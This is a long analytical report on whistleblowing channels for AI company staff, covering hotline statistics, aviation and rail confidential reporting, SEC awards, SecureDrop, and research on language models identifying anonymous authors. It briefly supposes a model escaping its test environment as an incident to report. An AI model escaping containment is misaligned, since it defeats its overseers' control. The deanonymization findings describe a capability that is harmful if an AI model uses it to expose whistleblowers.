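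At the median organisation, reporters logged back in at least once for 31 per cent of anonymous reports, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the peak of 36 per cent in 2019. So most anonymous reporters never return to see whether an investigator has a question, although Young's participants trusted an anonymous employee much less when he left a question unanswered. The figure doesn't show how many reporters had a question waiting, or how many of those who returned answered it.

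Complaints of retaliation made up 1.2 per cent of reports, up from 0.96 per cent in 2022, and investigators substantiated only 16 per cent of those complaints. Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on the manager's motive. The low share of complaints may also understate the problem, since an employee who thinks the company punished her for one report has little reason to trust it with another.

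### Regions, and Safecall's clients

About 82 per cent of NAVEX's reports come from North America. According to NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report*, the median share of anonymous reports was 52 per cent at organisations based there and roughly 60 per cent elsewhere. North American organisations received 1.86 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.77 in Europe, and closed them in 26 days, compared with 51. Retaliation made up 1.23 per cent of reports to North American organisations and 0.90 per cent of reports to European ones. Substantiation rates were between 41 and 45 per cent in every region.

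When NAVEX sorts reports by the reporter's location instead of the organisation's headquarters, the ranking changes and reports from Europe become the least anonymous, with a median of 50 per cent anonymous. This median may mean very little, because many multinationals probably receive only a few reports a year from Europe, and a company that receives two can only have an anonymous share of 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

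Safecall's anonymous share is almost the same as NAVEX's, at 56 per cent, but it has been rising. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that the named share fell from 37 per cent in 2019 to 25 per cent. The remaining fifth or so presumably came from people who gave their names to Safecall but not to their employers, which makes those reports confidential. A third vendor, Ethico, also found that fewer reporters were identifying themselves in 2026, according to an article on the law firm Littler's website.

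Safecall's increase in anonymous reporting could come entirely from the shift to web forms, although employees may have become more afraid. Web forms accounted for 30 per cent of its reports in 2019 and account for 71 per cent now, and 63 per cent of web reports are anonymous. Those figures imply that about 39 per cent of its other reports are anonymous. If both rates had been the same in 2019, about 46 per cent of all reports would have been anonymous that year. Safecall puts the increase since then at 9 per cent, which would put the 2019 share at 47 per cent if it is counting percentage points.

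### Why a lower substantiation rate doesn't prove dishonesty

Suppose half of all reports are true, whether or not the reporter gives a name. Investigators confirm 80 per cent of the true reports when they can question the reporter and 50 per cent when they can't, and they never confirm a false one. They would then confirm 40 of every 100 named reports and 25 of every 100 anonymous ones. The substantiation rate for anonymous reports would be 15 percentage points lower, even though they are true just as often.

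The same two rates would appear if investigators were equally good at confirming both kinds of report but only 31 per cent of the anonymous ones were true. Investigators may also give up on anonymous reports sooner because they trust them less. The auditors in Guthrie's experiment did trust anonymous reports less, but they didn't plan to spend less on them.

NAVEX's method also complicates the comparison because it leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. In the example, suppose investigators close every true report they can't confirm for that reason, and correctly reject every false one. The rates become 40 out of 90 for named reports and 25 out of 75 for anonymous ones, or 44 and 33 per cent, not far from the real figures. But suppose they also close a fifth of the false named reports and half of the false anonymous ones because they lack the information to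 reject them. Both rates are then 50 per cent, even though investigators still fail to confirm half of the true anonymous reports.

Named and anonymous reports also arrive by different routes.

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Substantiated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |

If investigators confirmed named and anonymous reports equally often within each route, the mix of routes alone would produce substantiation rates of about 51 per cent for named reports and 38 per cent for anonymous ones. This calculation is rough, because it combines medians with shares of all reports, but it accounts for nearly the whole gap. Names may still matter, since in-person reports may be confirmed more often because the investigator knows whom to ask. Another possible reason is that some of the people reporting in person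 are managers who already have evidence of the problem they are passing on.

The subject of a report makes a smaller difference. Of reports about data privacy, only 8 per cent were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 74 per cent. Of reports about discrimination, 40 per cent were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32 per cent. If investigators had substantiated named and anonymous reports at the same rate within each of NAVEX's 24 subjects, the mix of subjects would still have produced overall rates of about 54 per cent for named reports and 49 per cent for anonymous ones.

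People outside the company, such as suppliers and customers, are less likely than employees to report anonymously (45 per cent compared with 58), yet investigators substantiate only 33 per cent of their reports, compared with about 44 per cent for employees. Outsiders may be more willing to give their names because they have less to lose, and may be right less often because they see less of what happens inside the company.

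A better test would compare named and anonymous reports about things a company can check in its own records, such as whether a safety test took place. If the gap vanished for those reports, its cause would probably be the lack of conversation with anonymous reporters rather than dishonesty. NAVEX's closest category to a skipped safety test is product quality and safety. Investigators substantiated 69 per cent of all reports in that category, but NAVEX doesn't give separate rates for named and anonymous ones.

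Even at face value, 34 per cent is high enough to justify investigating. In the earlier example, a $50,000 investigation was justified if the chance of wrongdoing exceeded 5 per cent. At a company with NAVEX's median rates, if every report reached a verdict, 100 reports would include about 19 substantiated anonymous ones and 22 substantiated named ones. If the company stopped accepting anonymous reports, it could lose nearly half of its substantiated cases, unless some of those reporters were willing to give their names.

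### Do more reports mean a healthier company?

NAVEX's median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. Safecall received one report for every 365 employees, compared with one for every 520 in 2020. A post on Safecall's website, *The state of speak‑up culture in 2026* (2026), attributes the rise to growing confidence in independent channels, but the benchmark report itself says the cause may also be a change in the risks companies face or the influence of the media.

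*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the main academic evidence, analysing nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies. NAVEX supplied the data but withheld the reporters' own words and anything that could identify them. Stubben and Welch could see what each report was about, whether the reporter gave a name, how the reporter knew, how often managers opened the file and what they concluded. They couldn't judge whether the managers' conclusions were right. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned human resources and only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting, the subject for which American law requires these systems.

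Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. Although more reports might reflect more wrongdoing, they may also help managers learn about problems in time to fix them. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an early version of the study, Stubben and Welch say that a high number of reports indicates "an effort by management to get ahead of problems".

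That summary overstates the result. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch mention that companies using their systems more actively are typically older and more profitable. Such companies may have better managers, who both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so more reports could accompany fewer lawsuits even if no report ever prevented one. The 2020 study controls for other differences between companies, but good management is hard to measure.

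The result is better evidence against the opposite belief, that a company with few reports has few problems. Stubben and Welch found that many executive teams aimed to receive no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

The number of reports depends on how much misconduct employees see and how willing they are to report it. If 20 employees at one company see misconduct and half report it, while 100 at another see it and a tenth report it, both companies receive 10 reports. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a separate estimate of how many employees saw misconduct, which a garbled survey could provide in a large workforce.

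Counting methods also affect reporting rates. Organisations that log complaints from every source had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that log only web and telephone reports. NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than 10 reports a year, so a company with 300 employees can appear in its data only if it receives at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees. The exclusion probably explains part of the high median of 3.27 among organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. A small AI company that compared itself with that figure could wrongly conclude that its staff report unusually little.

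Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety at an AI company. A company that releases a dangerous model without breaking any law may face neither, even if its managers ignored many warnings.

### Anonymous and second-hand reports

Stubben and Welch argue that some employees would stay silent if they couldn't report anonymously, for example because their supervisor is involved. If so, comparing the substantiation rates of named and anonymous reports misses the main benefit of anonymity, since many of the anonymous reports might never have been made otherwise.

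Stubben and Welch also studied how reporters learned of the misconduct. In NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, Welch says that second-hand reports are more valuable and credible than he and Stubben had thought. One possible reason is that people who report what happened to themselves are often in a dispute with the person they accuse, while colleagues who heard about it have less at stake.

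If the company takes second-hand reports seriously, a friend on another team could report the cancelled test for the tester, and suspicion would no longer fall only on the twelve. The friend would need to include enough detail for investigators to find the test logs, but wouldn't need to quote the message that only four people received.

### What an AI company could publish

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority publishes figures on the reports it receives from whistleblowers. Its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* (2026) shows how reports arrived, what they were about and what level of action the regulator took, though confidentiality rules limit what the regulator can say about individual cases. An AI company could publish similar totals for its own whistleblowing channel.

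| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports per 100 staff, by route | Whether staff use the channel | It rises with misconduct as well as with trust |
| Share of investigators' questions that anonymous reporters answer | Whether two-way contact works | Investigators may ask only easy questions |
| Reports confirmed, rejected and closed for lack of information | How often investigators reach a conclusion | Investigators may reject true reports |
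| Time to close a case | Whether reports sit unread | Staff may mark a case closed when they refer it elsewhere |
| Action after confirmed reports | Whether reporting changes anything | "Training" may mean very little |
| Retaliation complaints and their outcomes | Whether reporters suffer for speaking | Victims may have left or lost trust in the channel |

NAVEX warns that closing times are often misleading, because many cases closed on the day they arrive are still under investigation in another department. Across NAVEX's clients, 13.7 per cent of substantiated reports led to no action, but the share was 35.9 per cent at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees.

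Most of these measures would be unreliable at a single AI company because it would receive too few reports. A company with 3,000 employees and NAVEX's median reporting rate would receive about 50 reports a year, 27 of them anonymous. Even if the company reached a verdict on every report, the margin of error on the gap between named and anonymous substantiation rates would be about 27 percentage points, so a real gap of 16 points could easily disappear or double by chance. At the rate across NAVEX's clients, the company would receive a report about product quality and safety only once every three years. An AI company would presumably receive more of these, but perhaps still only a handful.

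Publishing such small numbers could also expose a reporter. If the company announces that it received one anonymous report about safety testing between July and September, the manager who cancelled the test in August learns that somebody has reported him, and he knows which twelve people to suspect. Even if the company publishes only running totals, he could learn the same thing by subtracting the previous quarter's total from the latest one.

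The company can reduce this risk by publishing once a year, merging subjects into broad categories and withholding any count below, say, ten. But these precautions would hide most of the safety reports, which are the ones outsiders care about. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could instead read those files and publish a judgement on how well the company handled the reports.

A regulator could also combine several companies' figures. Ten times as many reports would reduce the margin of error from 27 points to about 9. A manager who read that the industry had received 15 reports about safety testing would also learn little about his own team. But readers wouldn't learn which company had ignored its reports, so the regulator would have to follow that up privately.

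## Confidential reporting to outside bodies

A company hotline sends a complaint to the organisation it concerns, and many whistleblowers eventually look for someone else to tell. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker compiled, half of the first reports and more than 80 per cent of the last ones went outside the organisation. An outside body that knows a whistleblower's name can confirm that she is an insider and phone her with questions. It can also protect her, provided it has no power to punish her, passes on her information without her name, and erases her name once it no longer needs it.

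### How NASA handles a pilot's mistake

TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974. A United Airlines crew had come close to the same accident that October, and United had told its own pilots. But NASA recalls in its safety newsletter that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, created a reporting programme and then asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it, but the reports go to NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences.

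Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies at the wrong altitude. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens if he reports it.

1. He files a form online or by post. The top of the form, called the identity strip, carries his name and address, and NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send a warning without his name to an organisation able to deal with it.
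3. The analysts combine his report with any others about the same event and decide whether it needs fuller analysis. One of them may phone him to clear up details.
4. NASA returns the identity strip to him and removes everything that could identify him from its own records.
5. Reports that received fuller analysis go into a public database after a final check, and NASA destroys the originals.

The pilot now has the only proof that he made the report. If the FAA finds out about his error in some other way, he can produce the strip. The FAA may still rule that he broke a regulation, but it won't fine him or suspend his certificate if the violation was inadvertent, he has had no other violation in the past five years, and he can prove that he reported this one within ten days of committing or discovering it. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of qualification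 or competence. NASA also passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.

This immunity gives people less reason to lie than the job protection in the Hamburg experiments, where an employee could save her job by accusing an innocent manager. A pilot gains nothing by inventing an error, because the waiver only cancels the penalty for the error he reports. He might still blame a controller for his own error, which is one reason to compare several reports of the same event. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a pilot whose report it traces.

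### What two million reports can measure

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, when its total passed two million. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the charter aviation safety group ACSF, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025.

As with company hotlines, a rising total doesn't mean the problem is getting worse, because there may be more flights or easier ways to report. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, presumably because the pandemic grounded many aircraft. The waiver probably skews the sample too, because it is most useful to pilots who expect the FAA to find out anyway. The reports may therefore over-represent mistakes that somebody else noticed.

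The public database includes only some of the reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, said in an old InvestigateWest article that experts reviewed every report within three days, but NASA fully processed only about 20 per cent. She also said that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. Because NASA destroys the originals, a researcher who doubts a report can't go back to its author.

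The system is much better at finding particular hazards, for which one report can be enough. In 2023 NASA told Los Angeles International Airport about confusing markings around a taxiway, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another warning led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed a holding pattern in different directions. The recipients could check these warnings by looking at the tarmac or the charts, so they didn't need to know who had made the reports.

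NASA issued only about 1,550 such warnings between 2014 and 2023, or about one for every 600 reports. It can't force anyone to act on them. An AI scheme that received 50 reports a year might go years without issuing a warning if its reports were no more serious than the average pilot's.

### Close calls on American railroads

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS, applies the same idea to railroads and adds protection from discipline by the employer. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) started it in 2007 and tried it at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. NASA now receives the reports, removes the names and sends the rest to a peer review team at the railroad. The team, which includes union representatives, managers and usually a federal inspector, looks for causes and proposes remedies. Under an agreement with the unions and the FRA, the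 railroad does not discipline employees for the events that the agreement covers.

Researchers followed each of the four railroads for five years, using interviews and Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) programme data with identifying details removed. Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two, and safety culture improved at all four. In a presentation for the FRA, Reilly (2017) reports reductions in the trials of 50 per cent in one type of derailment, 18 per cent in injuries and 39 per cent in disciplinary hearings.

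These are selected successes from railroads that had agreed to take part, so they don't show what the scheme would achieve elsewhere. The drop in disciplinary hearings also partly reflects what the railroads had promised. Some of the accident numbers are small. Reilly reports 31 per cent fewer derailments at one railroad's largest yard, which he estimates as 1.4 fewer a year. That implies about 16 derailments over five years instead of 23, and the difference could be luck.

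A later evaluation covered the whole programme, but safety was even harder to measure. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, held discussions with five railroads and with NASA, ran two workshops and surveyed staff at ten railroads. Only one of the five was a freight railroad, because fewer accepted than the researchers had hoped. Most railroads tracked their reports and remedies so informally that the researchers couldn't measure results at each railroad and relied mainly on what people told them.

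Of the 232 remedies that could be classified, about 44 per cent were changes to procedures, training or supervision, 27 per cent were signs or other information, 16 per cent were engineering changes, and 14 per cent were requests for employees to behave differently, for instance by wearing protective equipment. The list shows that employees' reports led to changes, which gives their colleagues a reason to send more reports, though it doesn't show how many accidents the remedies prevented.

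### Where trust failed

Employees told Multer and colleagues that they strongly trusted NASA's handling of their names. But at very small railroads, a manager could often identify the reporter from the time of day or the kind of job, even if NASA kept the name secret. The FRA is testing peer review teams made up of outsiders to deal with this. The tester faces the same risk on a team of twelve.

Some employees also reported an event believing that the agreement covered it, then faced discipline when the peer review team decided that it didn't. The rules became harder to interpret once trains carried automatic control systems that recorded speeding. Railroads then learned about incidents that previously only the driver might have known about, and the agreements needed revision. An AI company that logs its staff's work would likewise have to decide in advance whether an engineer who reports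 skipping a test still gets immunity if the logs already show that she skipped it.

NASA's precautions make reports slower and less detailed. It holds every report for at least 30 days to make the reporter harder to identify, and processing can take up to 90 days. It can warn a railroad about urgent hazards sooner, but this can still take up to five days. Analysts remove details that might identify someone, and frightened employees leave them out to begin with, so the peer review team often can't work out what happened. When NASA phones for more information, only 50 to 60 per cent of employees respond. Some don't trust the call, and others don't answer unknown numbers.

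In March 2023, all the largest American freight railroads committed to joining the scheme, but a recent trial at one of them struggled. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers the first nine months at three terminals. The railroad had planned a one-year trial, and employees had already seen it end other safety initiatives after a year. Managers and union representatives introduced the scheme between jobs over two days, so anyone who was absent or joined later missed the introduction. Reporting varied between the terminals, and reports often lacked detail.

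The trial's peer review teams had local knowledge that helped them interpret vague reports, but each team looked only at its own terminal. One team replaced outdated terminology that had caused a safety problem. When researchers asked, it agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it hadn't alerted those terminals. According to the evaluation, employees come to trust such a scheme when they see that colleagues who report aren't disciplined and that improvements follow. A short trial gives them few chances to see either, so low participation in the first year is weak evidence that a scheme can't work.

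### Two British schemes

Britain has similar schemes. CHIRP, a confidential programme for aviation, began in 1982 and is now an independent charity that also covers shipping. NASA's briefing lists it among the systems that applied the American model. CIRAS, the railway counterpart, began in Scotland in 1996, and the government extended it across the network after the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people in 1999.

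Both schemes ask for the reporter's name but keep it from her employer. Neither can offer immunity, so they depend on secrecy and on companies' willingness to respond. CIRAS removes the identifying details, puts the concern to the company responsible and passes the reply back to the reporter. That would suit the tester better than a public database where NASA has removed the company's name. If the company replied that another team had run the missing test, she could say whether that was plausible. But her manager would know straight away that someone had complained about his team.

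### Paying for evidence of fraud

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wants evidence against particular companies, so it can't discard the companies' names. Its whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010, pays people for that evidence. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), someone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC normally presumes that a whistleblower should receive the full 30 per cent if the award would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against her, such as taking part in the fraud or unreasonably delaying her report.

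A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously and still claim a reward if she files through a lawyer. The lawyer must certify that he has verified her identity. She signs the form under penalty of perjury, and he keeps the signed copy, which he must hand over if the SEC suspects that she knowingly lied. The SEC must learn who she is before it pays her. Until then, her lawyer keeps her identity confidential and can pass on the SEC's questions. If he also checks her employment and tells the SEC, it learns that she is an insider, which makes her credible, without learning her name. A lawyer who earns a share of the award has good reason to reject a weak case, though he also has reason to reject a serious one that is unlikely to produce a large fine.

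Recent totals vary widely. The 2024 figures come from the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and the 2026 figures come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |
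| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | Over $158 million |

The number of tips is a poor guide to how many people are coming forward. Two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without theirs, the total rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, while the full total rose by 8 per cent. The amount awarded depends heavily on a few large cases; in 2024, two award recipients shared about $98 million.

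Most people who apply for an award don't get one. In 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 individuals, nearly six for every person it rewarded, often because the information never reached the investigators or because they didn't use it. One whistleblower won an award for substantially advancing an investigation but received nothing, because the SEC hadn't collected any money. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in that quarter. The SEC awarded more than $158 million over the rest of the year, so those denials don't show that the programme has stopped paying. Still, in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, sees signs that the agency has become stingier.

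The SEC's 2025 report omits the number of claims waiting for a decision and how long they take. It describes a faster procedure for rejecting simple claims, and the SEC barred five people from the programme that year for repeatedly filing frivolous ones. The SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million in 2025 but awarded only about $60 million, so much of the money must have gone to people who won awards earlier, which suggests that payments can be delayed. Outten & Golden (2026), another law firm, notes that the agency cut its staff by 17 per cent during the year.

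### What the SEC programme's results show

Beri and Baker cite more than $4 billion in penalties from the SEC programme between 2010 and 2023 as part of its strong track record. This is good evidence that tips can lead to large cases, but it doesn't show how many of those cases the SEC would have brought anyway, or how many frauds companies avoided for fear of a tip. A successful programme might collect less over time, because companies would commit less fraud.

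Awards are a percentage of the money collected, so a regulator that brings fewer cases offers whistleblowers less, even if the law still promises them 30 per cent. Legal 500 reports that SEC enforcement actions fell by 24 per cent in fiscal year 2026, to 348, and that the money the SEC obtained or ordered fell from $17.9 billion to about $1.1 billion. The number of tips hardly changed.

### Which channel would suit an AI company?

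The aviation and rail schemes are meant to help people learn from errors, while the SEC programme is meant to punish wrongdoing, and most of their other differences follow from that.

| | Aviation and rail | SEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the reporter gains | Immunity from some penalties | A share of the money collected |
| What happens to her name | The receiving body removes it | Her lawyer can withhold it until payment |
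| What happens to the company's name | NASA removes it from public records | Investigators need it |
| Who can act on the report | Whoever controls the hazard | The regulator, which can bring a case |
| Main weakness | Nobody may be obliged to act | It needs a violation of the law |

How well either would handle a skipped safety test depends on why nobody ran it. If a tester misread the schedule and forgot, she should be able to admit it without punishment, so the company can correct the schedule and other developers can check theirs. In the hypothetical case, though, a manager cancelled the test deliberately. A waiver for inadvertent mistakes wouldn't cover him, and the tester who reports him has no violation of her own to excuse. She needs protection from her employer, which the ASRS doesn't provide. A public record that omitted the company's name also wouldn't help an investigator who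 wanted the company's logs.

An enforcement channel is therefore better for reporting the cancelled test, provided that cancelling it broke the law. The tester might already be able to use the SEC programme if her company is publicly traded and had told investors that it tested every model before release. But the SEC would judge whether the company misled investors, not whether the model was safe.

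A reward might not persuade an employee to report. Suppose she would lose $2 million in shares if the company dismissed her, and thinks her report has a one in ten chance of leading to a $20 million penalty. An award of 30 per cent of the penalty would be worth $600,000 on average, so on financial grounds she should report only if she thinks the chance of losing her shares is below 30 per cent. California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. For one violation at that limit, the average award falls to $30,000, and she should report only if the chance is below 1.5 per cent. A state programme that copied the SEC's threshold would pay her nothing, since the penalty has to exceed $1 million. At an AI company, much larger penalties or rules against dismissal may matter more than the percentage awarded.

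Both channels are necessary when a company conceals an incident. An engineer might misconfigure a test environment and give a model access to the internet, and executives might then hide what happened. The engineer could help other developers avoid the same mistake, but she may keep quiet because she made it. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases were complicit in what they reported. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because of the whistleblowers' complicity. An aviation-style waiver would instead give the engineer a reason to come forward within ten days, perhaps before the executives had decided what to do. The waiver shouldn't cover the executives, because they concealed the incident deliberately.

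The designers of such a scheme would also have to decide what counts as an accident. The FAA excludes accidents from its waiver, partly because investigators have other ways to find out about a crash. But a model that briefly escapes its test environment may leave no trace outside the company. A scheme that excluded every escape that did harm could miss the incidents other developers most need to know about.

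The two channels should probably belong to different organisations. The FAA had NASA collect its reports because pilots wouldn't confess to the agency that punished them, and AI engineers might be just as wary of a regulator. Beri and Baker's proposed AI whistleblower office would pay rewards like the SEC's, and the EU AI Office's reporting channel also belongs to an enforcer, so neither is an obvious place for an engineer to admit a mistake. If the engineer told a body like NASA about the cover-up, it could explain how to report the executives to the regulator and let her decide whether to do it.

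A lawful but dangerous decision is the hardest of the three cases. The SEC programme doesn't reward reports of lawful conduct. The ASRS accepts reports of hazards even when no one has broken a rule, so a similar body could hear from a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release. But that body would normally send the warning to whoever has the authority to remove the hazard, who might be the executives who approved the release. Unlike the airport with its painted X, they can't check whether the tester is right just by looking.

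Secrecy would also be harder than in aviation because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and readers could often guess which one a report described. A 30-day delay like the one on the railroads might protect the tester, but the company could release the model in the meantime. To be useful before a release, the receiving body would need experts who could judge the danger quickly and in private, and someone with the power to demand the test results or delay the launch. NASA has experts but no such power, and the SEC can demand documents only to investigate possible violations of securities law.

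## Technical ways to verify a reporter without naming them

NASA, CIRAS or a lawyer can confirm that a whistleblower is an insider because they know who she is. Any of them could also leak her name, or have to give it to a court. Software can do part of their work without anyone learning her name. Some systems carry a message without recording who sent it, and others prove that the sender works at a particular company. But what she writes in the message can still identify her.

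### How an unsigned report gives its author away

Employers can generally see which websites their staff visit on the company network and can read their work email, according to Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, which describes whistleblowing tools that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built in 2025. Psst, a non-profit that advises tech workers, therefore tells them to contact it from a personal computer or phone. Phone and email companies also keep records. The documentation for SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to journalists, says US authorities secretly obtained such records in many leak prosecutions.

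A document can also identify the person who leaked it, because the file may contain its author's name and the company may log who opens it. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model*, the security guide for another reporting system, warns that the software can't protect a whistleblower whose material identifies her as its only owner or a recent viewer. If the tester attaches a schedule that only two people opened that month, the company has two suspects, no matter how she sent it.

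A reporter who attaches nothing to her report may still reveal her identity by mentioning facts that few people know or by writing in a recognisable style. Language models have made such clues much easier to follow up.

### What language models can work out from text

People with anonymous online accounts have often counted on it taking an investigator hours to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it cheaply. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles that people had linked to from their accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and mixed them into a pool of about 89,000 accounts. Language models summarised what each account revealed. For each LinkedIn profile, they then either chose the most likely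 match from a shortlist of 100 accounts, with a confidence score, or gave no match.

Precision is the share of the models' guesses that are right, and recall is the share of people they correctly identify. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 55 per cent. When the researchers accepted only the most confident guesses, precision rose to 99 per cent and recall fell to 45 per cent, or about 445 correct identifications and four or five wrong ones. An older statistical method had a recall of 0.1 per cent. Increasing the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 gave people little extra protection, reducing recall at 90 per cent precision only from 68 to 55 per cent.

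In a test on 9,781 Reddit users, people who revealed less were harder to identify. The models tried to match users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. At 90 per cent precision, they identified 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Lermen and colleagues also gave a web-searching AI agent interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't fully verify this.

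The Hacker News result probably overstates the danger to careful people, since anyone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is making little effort to hide. The models also relied mainly on what people wrote about, such as their jobs and interests, rather than on style. A one-page report about a cancelled test reveals few such details. The tester would take a much bigger risk if she posted it from a pseudonymous account she had used for years to discuss her hobbies.

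Her employer, by contrast, has only twelve suspects and plenty of writing from each. Two sources give results for similarly small groups. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested models that were given only labels for the candidates and no samples of their writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes an experiment on film reviews and blog posts in which the model had one example to learn from.

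| Candidate authors | What the model had | Correct | Expected from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Labels only | 43% | 33% |
| 15 | Labels only | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | One example | About 85% | 10% |

Without samples, even the best of three models did little better than chance, identifying 13 of 30 texts and 12 of 150, when guessing would average 10 in each case. The 85 per cent figure is more worrying for the tester, because her employer has samples. But colleagues who write technical reports to the same template are probably harder to tell apart than bloggers.

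The length of the anonymous text also matters. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites research suggesting that attribution becomes highly reliable at around 10,000 words, perhaps twenty times the length of the tester's report. It also cites a finding that people with a distinctive style and narrow interests are easier to identify. The employer may have far more than 10,000 words of her writing to compare with the report. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a small model on each of eight authors' books and found that each model predicted its own author's unseen writing best. An employer might be able to train similar models on years of work email, although a short report would still provide little text to test.

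A reporter could try to disguise her writing style. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) finds that doing this by hand helps less than using software and is probably hard to keep up, though it may be the only option for someone without a safe computer. Software can remove too much of the content. In an example from *I Am No One* (2026), one privacy method hid a blogger's identity by reducing a long post to a single sentence. Another method shortened the post about as much and still failed to hide him. The paper's own method kept the content and hid the blogger, but its developers chose the example. Changing the style won't protect a reporter if her draft includes a fact that only three people know. A tester at an AI company would also be unwise to paste her draft into her employer's chatbot.

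### Sending a message and receiving a reply

News organisations run SecureDrop on their own servers, so no phone or email company holds a record of the exchange. The source connects through Tor, a network that relays her traffic so that the newsroom can't see her internet address. She receives a codename and uploads her documents, which the server encrypts. A journalist decrypts them on a computer that never goes online, then leaves a reply on the server, which she can read by logging back in with her codename. The newsroom can therefore question her without having any address for her, and experiments suggest that being questioned may help her credibility. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) explains that the main advantage is that journalists can't reveal a source's name if they never knew it.

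According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, which describes an early version, the server has access to codenames and messages before it encrypts them, and unencrypted messages may stay in its memory for up to 24 hours. An attacker who took control of the server could read them but, according to The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017), still couldn't learn the sources' internet addresses. Anyone who finds a source's codename can read replies she hasn't deleted and write to the journalist while posing as her. Her computer may also retain evidence that she used Tor, but usually not of what she used it for.

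*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement protocol for SecureDrop. It encrypts messages all the way between source and journalist, so the server can't read them. The source also wouldn't have to store anything on her own device.

GlobaLeaks is free software that companies, public bodies and activists can use to run their own reporting sites. An anonymous reporter receives a 16-digit receipt that works like SecureDrop's codename. She can use Tor or an ordinary browser. GlobaLeaks calls a report sent through an ordinary browser "confidential", because other parties may log the reporter's internet address even if the recipient doesn't know her name.

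GlobaLeaks doesn't remove metadata from files by default, because investigators may need it as evidence. An employer that monitors its network might also recognise the traffic pattern of filing a report, even though it can't read the contents. By default, GlobaLeaks deletes reports after 90 days, so there is less to leak later. But a tester who loses her job a year after reporting may need to prove she made the report, and her receipt may no longer open it.

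### Proving membership of a group

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks can hide the tester's name, but they don't prove that she is a tester. In 2001, Rivest, Shamir and Tauman's *How to Leak a Secret* introduced the ring signature, which proves that one member of a listed group signed a message without showing which one. Their example was a cabinet member who wants a journalist to know that a leak comes from the cabinet.

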